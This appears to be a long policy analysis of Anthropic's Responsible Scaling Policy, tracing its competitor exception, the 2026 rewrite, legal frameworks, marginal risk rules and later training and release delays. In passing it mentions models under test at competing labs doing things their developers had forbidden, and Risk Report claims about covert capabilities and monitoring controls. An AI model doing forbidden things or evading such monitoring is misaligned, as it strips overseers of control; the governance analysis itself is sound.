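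The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than a rival is weakest when the rival publishes its weights. If users can remove all of the rival's safeguards, the rival in effect blocks nothing, and a developer can meet the requirement by blocking a single request. Anthropic's argument that it would add little risk was also strongest in this case, so a low minimum may do less harm here than elsewhere. It would still leave Claude open to misuse by novices who cannot find or run the open model. The only useful protection against that misuse in OpenAI's clause is the condition about overall risk.

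### What SB 53 and the EU code allow

Anthropic could write any exceptions it wanted into a voluntary policy. Since 1 January 2026, it has also had to comply with SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces it to an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have regulated the largest models to prevent catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group to advise on a different approach.

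SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. As Anthropic describes it, developers of frontier models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but they have flexibility in how they implement their safety measures. If that is right, the law probably lets a developer lower its safeguards because of a competitor's conduct, as long as it discloses the change. A developer that lowered them without updating its framework would be in a much worse legal position, because the framework would no longer describe what it did.

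eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports Anthropic's argument that the bill stops rivals from rolling back safety commitments to gain an edge. When it published its own framework, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that under the law companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. The cautious version is more plausible for a transparency law, since a company willing to accept criticism can still roll back its commitments publicly. Anthropic had planned to do roughly that under footnote 17.

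The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI clearly allows comparisons with open models only for security. Google DeepMind's exception therefore fits the code better than footnote 17, which would have let Anthropic weaken its protections against misuse because of a rival's closed model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, requires its hypothetical developer to reduce any risk it finds unacceptable and then assess the risk again. A competitor's poor safeguards would not help the developer pass the reassessment, because they do not make its own model any safer. The developer would have to take those safeguards into account earlier, when it defines which risks are acceptable. METR warns that its example may not follow the code in every respect, so this is only a guide to how regulators might see the matter. The question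 mattered to Anthropic because it had announced that it intended to sign the code.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law. A company can weaken these additional protections without changing its legal document, unless it has promised them there too.

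Anthropic's legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. That framework and footnote 17 were both in force from 1 January to 24 February 2026. Using the footnote in that period would have lowered only the requirements in the RSP. Any equally strong promise in the compliance framework would still have applied until Anthropic changed that document too.

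The blogger Zvi sees the separation as a warning about mandatory risk reports in general. He argues that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if necessary. Anthropic says the RSP sets out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from legal requirements. Both descriptions can be true, and in either case the stricter promises may be the easiest to withdraw.

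When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it listed the risks the framework covers, the levels used to judge models, and the approach to safeguards, stolen weights and safety incidents. It did not mention an exception based on what competitors do. This is weak evidence that the framework has no such exception, because Anthropic also did not mention footnote 17 when it announced version 2.0 of the RSP.

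## What replaced the clause in 2026

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic removed the pause commitment along with the competitor clause that qualified it. Version 2 had required the company to hold back any model that lacked the required safeguards, though it could lower that standard in response to a reckless competitor. Since 24 February 2026, Anthropic has had to delay only if its competitors are well behind or have shown that they are careful.

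The reversal matters most when nobody knows how careful a competitor is. Under version 2, the duty stayed in place unless Anthropic changed its policy. Under version 3, Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Such evidence will often be as hard to get as it was under footnote 17.

Some of Anthropic's plans still do not depend on anyone else. It now separates what it expects to do as a company from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For models that could help a novice with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Footnote 17 would have let it weaken those protections because a rival's were poor. Version 3 has no such exception, so the new policy is arguably firmer on this point.

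Anthropic also dropped its promise to withdraw a model or delete its weights if the protections fell short. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the dangers its models pose. If it departs from a safeguard described in the report, it has to track and report the change, and should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

### Which models count

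Appendix A contains the duties that depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and development. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does not count as highly capable on that basis alone, however poor its safeguards are.

Anthropic has changed this threshold twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of the AI progress of 2018 to 2024 into one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, replaced that test with two others, either of which was enough. The first was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second was met if AI progress had accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research.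 The policy defined dramatic acceleration as progress, observed or expected by Anthropic, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.

In July, in version 3.4, Anthropic made the acceleration test harder to pass. The pace must now also be double the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

Suppose Anthropic measures progress in points on an index. The fastest sustained rise before AI helped was 10 points a year. Without AI's help, progress would now have slowed to 6 points a year, but Anthropic expects 13 with it. Under version 3.1, 13 was fast enough because it is more than double 6. Under version 3.4, the pace would have to reach 20, double the earlier 10.

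Anthropic explained that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at a steady pace, whereas the threshold is supposed to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose. It also means that the duties in Appendix A begin later than they would have under the April wording.

### When Anthropic is clearly ahead

The first duty applies if Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. The duty ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

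While it applies, this standard is much stricter than the old ASL-3 Security Standard. The argument must broadly follow Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. Under those recommendations, a developer at this threshold should show that using the model or stealing its weights would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state or malicious employees with full access, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer's precautions should constrain even its chief executive. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

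But the delay may end before Anthropic meets this standard. Suppose its nearest competitor is eight months behind, and Anthropic needs a year to finish its safety work. If it considers any lead under three months insignificant, it must delay for about five months. It may then resume with seven months of safety work left. Under version 2, a pause in training could not end early in this way unless Anthropic changed the policy.

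Anthropic also needs less evidence to end the delay than to begin it. It must have clear evidence of its lead to begin, but it can stop once it no longer believes the lead is significant, so a rumour about a competitor's next model might be enough to end the delay.

This rule follows from Anthropic's argument about competition. A developer with a long lead can stop without a careless competitor overtaking it in the meantime. But leads may be rare or short. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

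### When every close competitor is careful

The next duty applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have developed a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.

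This duty ends once Anthropic has caught up, or presumably if the evidence about any competitor is no longer convincing. One careless company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from it. If Anthropic thinks each of three close competitors has an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all three are is only about 51%. With five competitors, it falls to 33%. The duty becomes less likely to apply as more companies reach the frontier, which is also when a race is most dangerous.

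Anthropic did not specify how to compare companies that are good at different things. One competitor might have the best security and another the best defences against misuse. Since Anthropic has to match competitors' "overall" level, it could probably offset a weakness in one area with a strength in another.

Both duties also depend on what "soon" means. If it means three months, Chinese developers may not count, and Anthropic has to consider only a few American companies. If it means a year, Chinese developers probably do count, and Anthropic would find it harder to show either that nobody will soon catch up or that everybody who might catch up is careful. A longer reading of "soon" therefore weakens both duties. A careless company several years behind clearly doesn't cancel either of them, whereas under footnote 17 a distant competitor could have mattered once it reached CBRN-3.

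The rule gives competitors better incentives than the footnote did. Under version 2, a competitor gained nothing by proving to Anthropic that it was careful, because Anthropic owed the same safeguards anyway. Under version 3, competitors can hold Anthropic to their standard if they all prove they are careful. Anthropic hopes such commitments will help avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom, in which companies that would prefer to be careful cut corners because they wrongly expect others to. The rule can't help much if a competitor cuts corners deliberately.

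If two companies adopt the same rule, though, each has to delay only once it has good evidence about the other, so one of them has to be careful first, before the rule requires it.

### When a competitor has one better safeguard

The last commitment in Appendix A covers a single safeguard and is not limited to highly capable models. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a measure that reduces an important risk significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt that measure at a cost comparable to or lower than the competitor's. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match or exceed the result, but it does not necessarily have to delay anything.

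For example, a competitor might publish a filter that stops twice as many jailbreaks as Anthropic's and costs little to run. Anthropic would have to try to build one as good, but it set no deadline for doing so and could keep selling Claude in the meantime. If the competitor kept its costs secret, Anthropic would also have to guess whether it could match those costs.

This is the weakest of the three commitments, but it is the most likely to apply in an ordinary year because it requires only one careful competitor, regardless of who is ahead.

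### Pauses that no rule requires

Appendix A lists situations in which Anthropic would pause, and readers could have taken the list as complete. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other situations, and described this change in the changelog as mostly a clarification. The current wording is that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer.

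The words "strongly consider" do not require Anthropic to hold models back, but the company sometimes does so anyway. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and likely gave up much of "a several-month model lead". According to UA.News, Anthropic had still not identified any current model as past the research threshold in early November, so the appendix cannot have required the Mythos delay. Anthropic also described its November 2026 delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident.

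The same newsletter objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check such a delay, because only the company knows the original schedule and decides when its preparations are good enough. This is a fair complaint about voluntary pauses, and it also applies to most of Appendix A, because Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead, whether its competitors are careful and whether its own argument is strong.

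### The three versions in four situations

The table assumes that Anthropic has a model past the relevant threshold and cannot yet meet its own standard for protecting that model. For version 3, the table assumes the model is highly capable.

| Situation | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024–2026) | Version 3 (since February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause training or hold back the release until the protections are ready | Use interim measures that protect equally well, or withdraw the model; train nothing as strong until security is ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
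| Close rivals, all safe | The same | The same | Delay until Anthropic matches the rivals' overall level of risk reduction |
| Close rivals, one unsafe | The same, unless the rival is clearly a bad actor and a global catastrophe is imminent | The same, but Anthropic may lower the Required Safeguards | No duty to delay; Anthropic must explain the risk in a Risk Report |
| Rivals' safety unknown | The same | The same; unclear whether doubt about a rival is enough to use the competitor clause | No duty to delay; Anthropic must explain the risk in a Risk Report |

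Anthropic must still delay in the first two rows, though in the first the delay may end too early. The larger change is in the last two rows, which describe a close race where at least one company is careless or secretive. These situations are probably more realistic, because the leading companies are close together and disclose little about their security.

Even the third row differs from a permanent version of the old exception. To use the competitor clause, Anthropic would have had to lower its safeguards deliberately and defend the decision. Version 3 no longer has a fixed standard that would stop the company from continuing, so Anthropic does not have to lower anything.

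### Rules for arguments about marginal risk

Anthropic kept the reasoning behind footnote 17 in version 3. It may still argue that its models add relatively little to the danger, given the risks that other companies' models unavoidably pose. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis and has attached more conditions to it than the footnote had.

If Anthropic considers some of its models a significant risk in absolute terms, it must acknowledge this, even if their marginal contribution is small. This requirement applies whether or not Anthropic uses the argument to justify a decision. Under footnote 17, it could have presented Claude as a minor contributor to a risk created by others.

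Four more analyses become necessary if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk:

- how the capabilities and safeguards of its current and future models compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or building stronger ones, including for safety research and policy;
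- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risk and encourage regulation.

The 2026 replacement adds a comparison of capabilities, which the footnote did not require. It also adds an analysis of benefits, which covers the better argument for continuing, that a careful developer at the frontier can make others safer. Anthropic now has to make that argument explicitly if it wants to rely on it.

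Version 3 weakens the rule about advocacy. Footnote 17 obliged Anthropic to lobby for regulation, but now Anthropic only has to describe the steps it took, and a short description of a small effort would presumably be enough. Anthropic still names policy advocacy as one way it will promote its recommendations to the industry.

The approval process improved the most. The chief executive and the RSO normally approve a Risk Report alone, then share it with the Board and the LTBT. If a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the Board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the report. The LTBT can therefore refuse, whereas it could only advise on a use of footnote 17. Since version 3.2, the LTBT can also request an external review of any Risk Report. Footnote 17 had no time limit, but a new Risk Report is due within six months, and Anthropic would need both approvals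 again if it still relied on the marginal risk argument.

Anthropic might avoid a vote in two ways. A vote is required only if the argument plays a "major" role, and the policy lets the RSO make judgment calls about interpretation, so an executive who expected the LTBT to object could describe the comparison with competitors as a supporting point. Anthropic may also publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a much stronger model between two Risk Reports, and the approval rule does not cover those analyses.

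The rules also set no absolute limit on risk. Anthropic's definition requires only that its risks be "relatively lower" in view of everyone else's, so even a large risk could meet it if others' risks were larger. The directors and trustees would have to decide whether the added risk was acceptable, without a figure in the policy to guide them.

### The argument in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) defends the company's models mainly in absolute terms when it discusses misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It makes eight claims, none of which compares Claude with a competitor's model. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other controls would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophe.

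Anthropic also judged the risk from automated research to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees for the models that existed on 15 July. Anthropic did not have to rely on marginal risk for these two dangers, because a company that can show its models pose little risk need not argue that other companies' models are worse.

If Anthropic does rely on the argument in future, readers should be able to tell, because the report must include the four analyses. But they may not be able to judge the argument, because a comparison of Anthropic's future models with its competitors' would contain trade secrets, which the company may redact. If a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent a reader from assessing the report's conclusions, Anthropic must arrange a full external review. The reviewer sees almost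 everything and can publish disagreements, but not the confidential information behind them.

The more important dispute about the August report concerns the research threshold. Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter for safety, but under Appendix A it could decide whether Anthropic had any duty to delay.

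### Whether the duties apply now

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold, based partly on its expectations for future models. This determination brings Appendix A much closer to use. A day earlier, the company had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because no particular model has to meet a threshold about the pace of progress.

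That makes Appendix A awkward to apply, because its duties concern a highly capable *model*. Anthropic has not said which future model it has in mind, or when it expects to build it. If the model is imminent, the duty for a company in the lead could already apply. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

Outside evidence suggests that the threshold is at least close. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's wider investigation, which found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

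Even if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, it is probably not required to delay. Leading companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else will soon build one. There is also no strong evidence that every close competitor has contained catastrophic risk, since several of them recently reported that models under test did things their developers had forbidden. On this reading, Anthropic is in one of the bottom two rows of the table.

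Anthropic must still carry out the measures it promised regardless of competitors. They include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, doing ambitious security research, systematically testing its models' alignment, and reporting on all of this with at least one external reviewer. These measures could reduce the risk considerably, but none of them requires Anthropic to wait until they are finished.

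### Anthropic's reasons and the criticism

Anthropic's main reason for the change was the danger of pausing alone while careless competitors carried on. The company also wrote that this had not yet happened, so a critic could ask why it did not keep the pause commitment and use the competitor clause if the need arose.

The best reply is GovAI's point that relying on the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate its added risk. Under version 3, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop, so it may assess risk more honestly. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but some of the incentive now applies to other judgments. Anthropic benefits from finding that a model is not highly capable, that its lead is insignificant, or that a comparison with competitors played only a minor role.

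Another reason, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic writes in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that tests have revealed less about risk than the first policies assumed. Anthropic also says that fixed lists of required controls proved too rigid for future models, and that it now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make.

This is a good reason to replace fixed lists with arguments, but it does not explain why competitors should affect whether Anthropic waits for a good argument before going ahead. If anything, tests that can't establish how dangerous Anthropic's own models are will establish even less about models it cannot examine, and version 3 depends on judging those models.

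Nathan Calvin, whose complaint Mowshowitz reproduces, says Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. This is accurate, except for the temporary duty that applies to a company in the lead. Amodei responded to Calvin's wider criticism by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying Mythos, filtering out biology requests aggressively and supporting SB 53. Mowshowitz accepts that these were substantial, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. The list is evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but Calvin's complaint is about what the company is bound to do when it would rather not.

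In June 2026, the techtrenches.dev newsletter criticised an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival never would. The same objection applies to the duty to match careful competitors, which a single careless company can cancel. It doesn't apply to the duty of a company in the lead, which needs no cooperation from anyone. The two duties were presumably meant to complement each other, but neither covers a close race with one careless company, which is the case that originally worried Anthropic.

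Mowshowitz himself criticizes the reasoning behind the policy. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei would welcome such a pause, only the lack of coordination prevents it, and version 3's conditional commitments are a sensible second best. If he would oppose even a universal pause, competitors are not the main reason that Anthropic keeps developing AI.

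Amodei also promises that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Unlike Appendix A, this promise does not depend on competitors. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time. Anthropic could answer that Risk Reports and outside reviewers exist partly to help it notice, and METR did question the company's account of its own acceleration. But Mowshowitz's doubt has some support, because Anthropic admitted in its share prospectus that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

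He is more positive about the Risk Reports, which he finds enlightening and sometimes embarrassing for the companies that write them. But he worries that nobody could specify a report that a company such as xAI or Meta would find hard to game. If he is right, Anthropic can't learn much from its competitors' reports about whether they are careful, and the duty to match them will rarely apply. A possible remedy is Anthropic's own recommendation that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. Until a third party does this, each company has to judge its competitors' arguments itself and has an interest in finding them inadequate.

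## Whether the exception emptied the promise to pause

A promise to pause is most useful when the company that made it would rather continue. A critic of the competitor clause can argue that Anthropic had excused itself in exactly those cases:

1. A pause costs a developer most when its rivals are close, because they can overtake it.
2. Close rivals are also the developers most likely to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards.
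3. The exception therefore becomes available just when the pause commitment would have held Anthropic back.

If this is right, Anthropic had promised to pause only when pausing was cheap.

### When a pause is expensive

The point about how much a pause would set Anthropic back is largely correct. Mathur reports that in November 2026 Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because so little time separates the leading American companies. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, compared with about a ninth of a one-year lead.

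A developer can lose a lot from a pause even when no competitor is close. Under section 6.2, Anthropic might have had to withdraw a model that customers were paying for, or delete the weights of one that had been very expensive to train.

The length of the pause matters too. Anthropic had not finished specifying the safeguards for its higher thresholds, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, thought they were generally understood to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could not plausibly be ready by then unless it paused, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Even a company with a comfortable lead would lose a great deal by doing either.

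### Whether close rivals are careless

A close rival, with models about as strong as Anthropic's, will probably reach CBRN-3 at about the same time, but it may still protect those models well. OpenAI was a close rival in the summer of 2025 and had documented fairly good safeguards for ChatGPT agent. The developers of open-weight models were further behind and could not protect a model once they had published it. Even a developer a year behind could have made the exception available without threatening Anthropic's lead.

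The exception therefore depended more on whether rivals were careless than on how close they were. Anthropic could not have used it against close but careful rivals, even though a pause would have badly hurt its competitive position. A single careless rival might have let Anthropic avoid a pause, even if that rival was too distant for the pause to do much harm. The critic's argument describes a race against a rival that is both close and careless. This case is important, but the clause would have emptied the promise only if Anthropic expected nearly every close race to be like that.

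A rough calculation with invented figures shows how nearly the exception emptied the promise to pause. Suppose Anthropic can finish its safeguards early for $100 million. Otherwise it has to pause, which costs $500 million when rivals are close and $100 million when they are not, and the two situations are equally likely. The calculation ignores any cost of using the exception.

| When Anthropic expects the exception to apply | Average cost of being unready |
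|---|---|
| Never | $300 million |
| In half of all cases, at random | $150 million |
| In every close race, and never otherwise | $50 million |
| In 60% of close races, and never otherwise | $150 million |

Preparing early is worthwhile as long as being unready costs more than $100 million on average. An exception that applies at random half the time leaves Anthropic a good reason to prepare, but one that applies in every close race removes that reason, even though Anthropic could use it no more often. The critic is therefore right that when an exception applies matters as well as how often. But in this example, early preparation would stop being worthwhile only if Anthropic expected the exception to cover more than 80% of close races.

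### Replies to the critic

Competition alone was not enough to trigger the clause. The other developer also had to pose a serious risk to the world, so two companies in a close race could not have used such a clause against each other if both protected their models well. Anthropic therefore could not have dropped its promise merely because it was about to lose. The requirement was a weaker limit when the rival was careless, because any badly protected model past CBRN-3 was arguably a serious risk.

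Another reply is that the clause said Anthropic "might" lower its safeguards, so it did not have to. The critic can say that a promise you can choose not to keep isn't much of a promise. But the full safeguards stayed in force unless somebody proposed a change, and the Board would probably have had to approve it. Directors, trustees and staff would have had a chance to object. If the safeguards had lapsed automatically when a competitor lacked them, nobody at Anthropic would have had to defend lowering them.

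The most important reply is that the Board could already amend any part of the policy for any reason. On this view, the footnote did not weaken the pause commitment. It attached duties, such as lobbying for regulation, to one use of a power the Board already had.

That is correct as a reading of the text, but it also weakens the defense of the policy. If the Board could cancel the pause commitment at any time, the commitment was fairly weak before anyone wrote the footnote. Anthropic's main reason to keep it was to avoid the embarrassment of abandoning it. Karnofsky similarly writes that the original idea never relied on ironclad commitments, only on companies working hard to avoid falling short of a standard they had publicly associated with safety.

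The footnote probably made falling short a little less embarrassing. A company that lowers its safeguards under a published exception can say that it followed its own policy, instead of having to amend the policy and explain the reversal. But to use the exception, Anthropic would have had to admit how dangerous AI had become, which is embarrassing in itself. It is unclear from the text which effect was larger.

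### What Anthropic had led people to expect

When Anthropic released version 3.0, Karnofsky wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. The claim about the warning is overstated, since version 1.0 had only the much narrower emergency exception.

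Karnofsky also admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself to pause unilaterally under some conditions, and he wrote that Anthropic was responsible for this.

That impression is understandable. In the introduction to version 2.2, Anthropic described the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. The exception was in a footnote near the end of the policy. Readers of that introduction could hardly have guessed the views of Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of these policies. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of their core goals, and that he never thought careful developers should slow down alone while others refused to.

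One blogger, reviewing the rewritten policy in April 2026, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that others had relied on, and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. The blogger accepted that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change course, and thought announcing the change openly was much better than quietly breaking the policy later. But the blogger still believed that a company suffers consequences for breaking its promises, even if the new policy is better.

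Another reader cited METR's original description, in which a developer would delay its AI if it needed more time for safeguards. The reader thought it would be odd if this applied only when everyone else was delaying too. METR discussed exceptions in the same text, so Karnofsky's reading also has some support.

Some people said they had never relied on the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever trusted the policy, and asked for credit for having called it empty. One commenter looked for an earlier written prediction and found none. Another remembered him making clear predictions of this kind in 2024, in front of more than 30 people.

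Footnote 17 only partly supports Karnofsky. Anthropic had warned that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold first, or was about to, and if the risk Anthropic itself added was small. Under version 3, Anthropic may be the first to pass a threshold, even if it adds a lot of risk, unless it has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful. The blogger makes nearly the same point. A close reader of the footnote would have expected a smaller change than Anthropic made.

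According to the blogger, hardly anyone argued that Anthropic should keep a bad rule just because it had promised to. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, because a rigid commitment can tie a company to measures that turn out not to help. That is a good argument for changing the rule, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people relied on the promise. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, Anthropic benefited from it before taking it back.

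### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

While the competitor clause was in force, Anthropic kept a demanding part of its promise. In May 2025, it activated the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low.

No major competitor appears to have announced comparable protections by then. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High level but expected later models to reach that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached Google's first critical level for help with weapons, and xAI did not launch Grok 4 until July. Competitors' safeguards were uneven over the following months.

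Anthropic could have tried to use the exception by arguing that OpenAI was on track to pass a threshold very close to CBRN-3 and had not yet shown that its protections would be equivalent. The argument would have been weak, but the footnote set no standard of proof. Anthropic activated its own safeguards instead.

Karnofsky says researchers gave priority to Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, largely because the RSP required Claude to be robust to jailbreaks. Other teams then had to put the filters into the product, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide whom to exempt. Anthropic also had to make sure partners who sold Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this without something very much like the RSP, though he is unsure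 whether it was worth the effort.

His account deserves some weight because he gives it in an essay arguing that Anthropic should replace that version of the policy. It is also the best evidence against the claim that the exception made the promise to pause empty. Anthropic's staff still did the work even though they knew that the company could amend its requirements and had a published excuse for doing so.

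The evidence on security is less clear. The policy led Anthropic to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes a large set of model weights harder to copy. But some staff believed that the ASL-3 Standard also required protection against sophisticated employees who were authorised to use the weights, and Karnofsky thought this was unrealistic in the time available. The month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the standard so that it no longer required protection against some insiders. This was an ordinary amendment, which Anthropic could make without mentioning a competitor.

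Anthropic did not have to pause in May 2025 either, because its safeguards were ready. The episode shows that the threat of a pause could make the company prepare, but it leaves open what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been a year late.

### The February 2026 rewrite against the footnote

Anthropic never reached that point under version 2, because it removed the pause commitment nine months later. By then Karnofsky had pressed for the change for about a year. If Anthropic had used footnote 17, it would have had to meet the conditions in the left-hand column.

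| Footnote 17 | The rewrite of February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Anthropic named no such developer in the policy |
| That developer poses a serious risk for the world | Anthropic was preparing for a danger that it said had not yet arisen |
| Anthropic's added risk would be small | Anthropic argued instead that pausing alone could make the world less safe |
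| Anthropic acknowledges the overall level of AI risk | Anthropic promised to assess its models' overall risk in regular Risk Reports |
| Anthropic invests significantly in seeking US regulation | Anthropic named policy advocacy as an aim but set no required amount |

Given the progress of open-weight models, Anthropic could reasonably have argued by January 2026 that the clause's trigger had been met, but it did not. Karnofsky mainly wanted the revision to correct what he saw as flaws in the policy's design. He wrote that it was not a response to a recent discovery that adequate regulation was unlikely, or to high catastrophic risk from current AI systems, because he doubted that the risk was high.

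Anthropic therefore used its ordinary power to amend the policy. It announced version 3.0 on 24 February, the day that version took effect, so the public had no real opportunity to comment first. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to publish a new text "prior to or on its effective date", which expressly allows same-day publication.

This is a problem for both the critic's argument and the reply about the Board. The exception did not empty the promise, because Anthropic did not use it. The duties in the footnote did not restrain the Board either. They would have required Anthropic to lobby for regulation if it had lowered one standard because of a reckless rival, but they did not apply to the much larger change of removing the whole pause commitment.

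The footnote may still have helped Anthropic informally. Karnofsky pointed to the earlier warnings when he defended the rewrite, and without them he would have had to rely on the general power to amend. The warnings made the change look more continuous with the old policy than it was.

The timing also partly supports the critic. Anthropic kept the pause commitment while it could meet the safeguards, and dropped it when its leadership saw a reasonable chance that the next set of safeguards would require a very long pause. Karnofsky would say the flaw became clear at that point, because a years-long pause by one company would have achieved little. He may be right, but whatever the reason, a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company withdraws it shortly before it becomes hard to keep.

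Anthropic gave up its promise to pause if it could not build the next set of protections, though it did not use the rewrite to weaken its existing ASL-3 protections.

### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic paused anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced two different kinds of delay, which some headlines ran together.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Nolan, it may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Mathur reports that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. It is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security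 issues in its internal systems.

The other hold affects release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. Amodei gave no end date for this hold. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

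The release hold does not seem to cover models that were already on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. According to techtrenches.dev, the newest versions of both came out on 9 November. Amodei wrote only that the hold was "recent", so it may have begun after those releases.

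When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research into stronger models. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. The newsletter objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research. This is a problem because a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

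Amodei wrote that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. Nolan reports rumours from the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a new way to use AI against encryption, but the company has not confirmed them and some experts think they were overblown.

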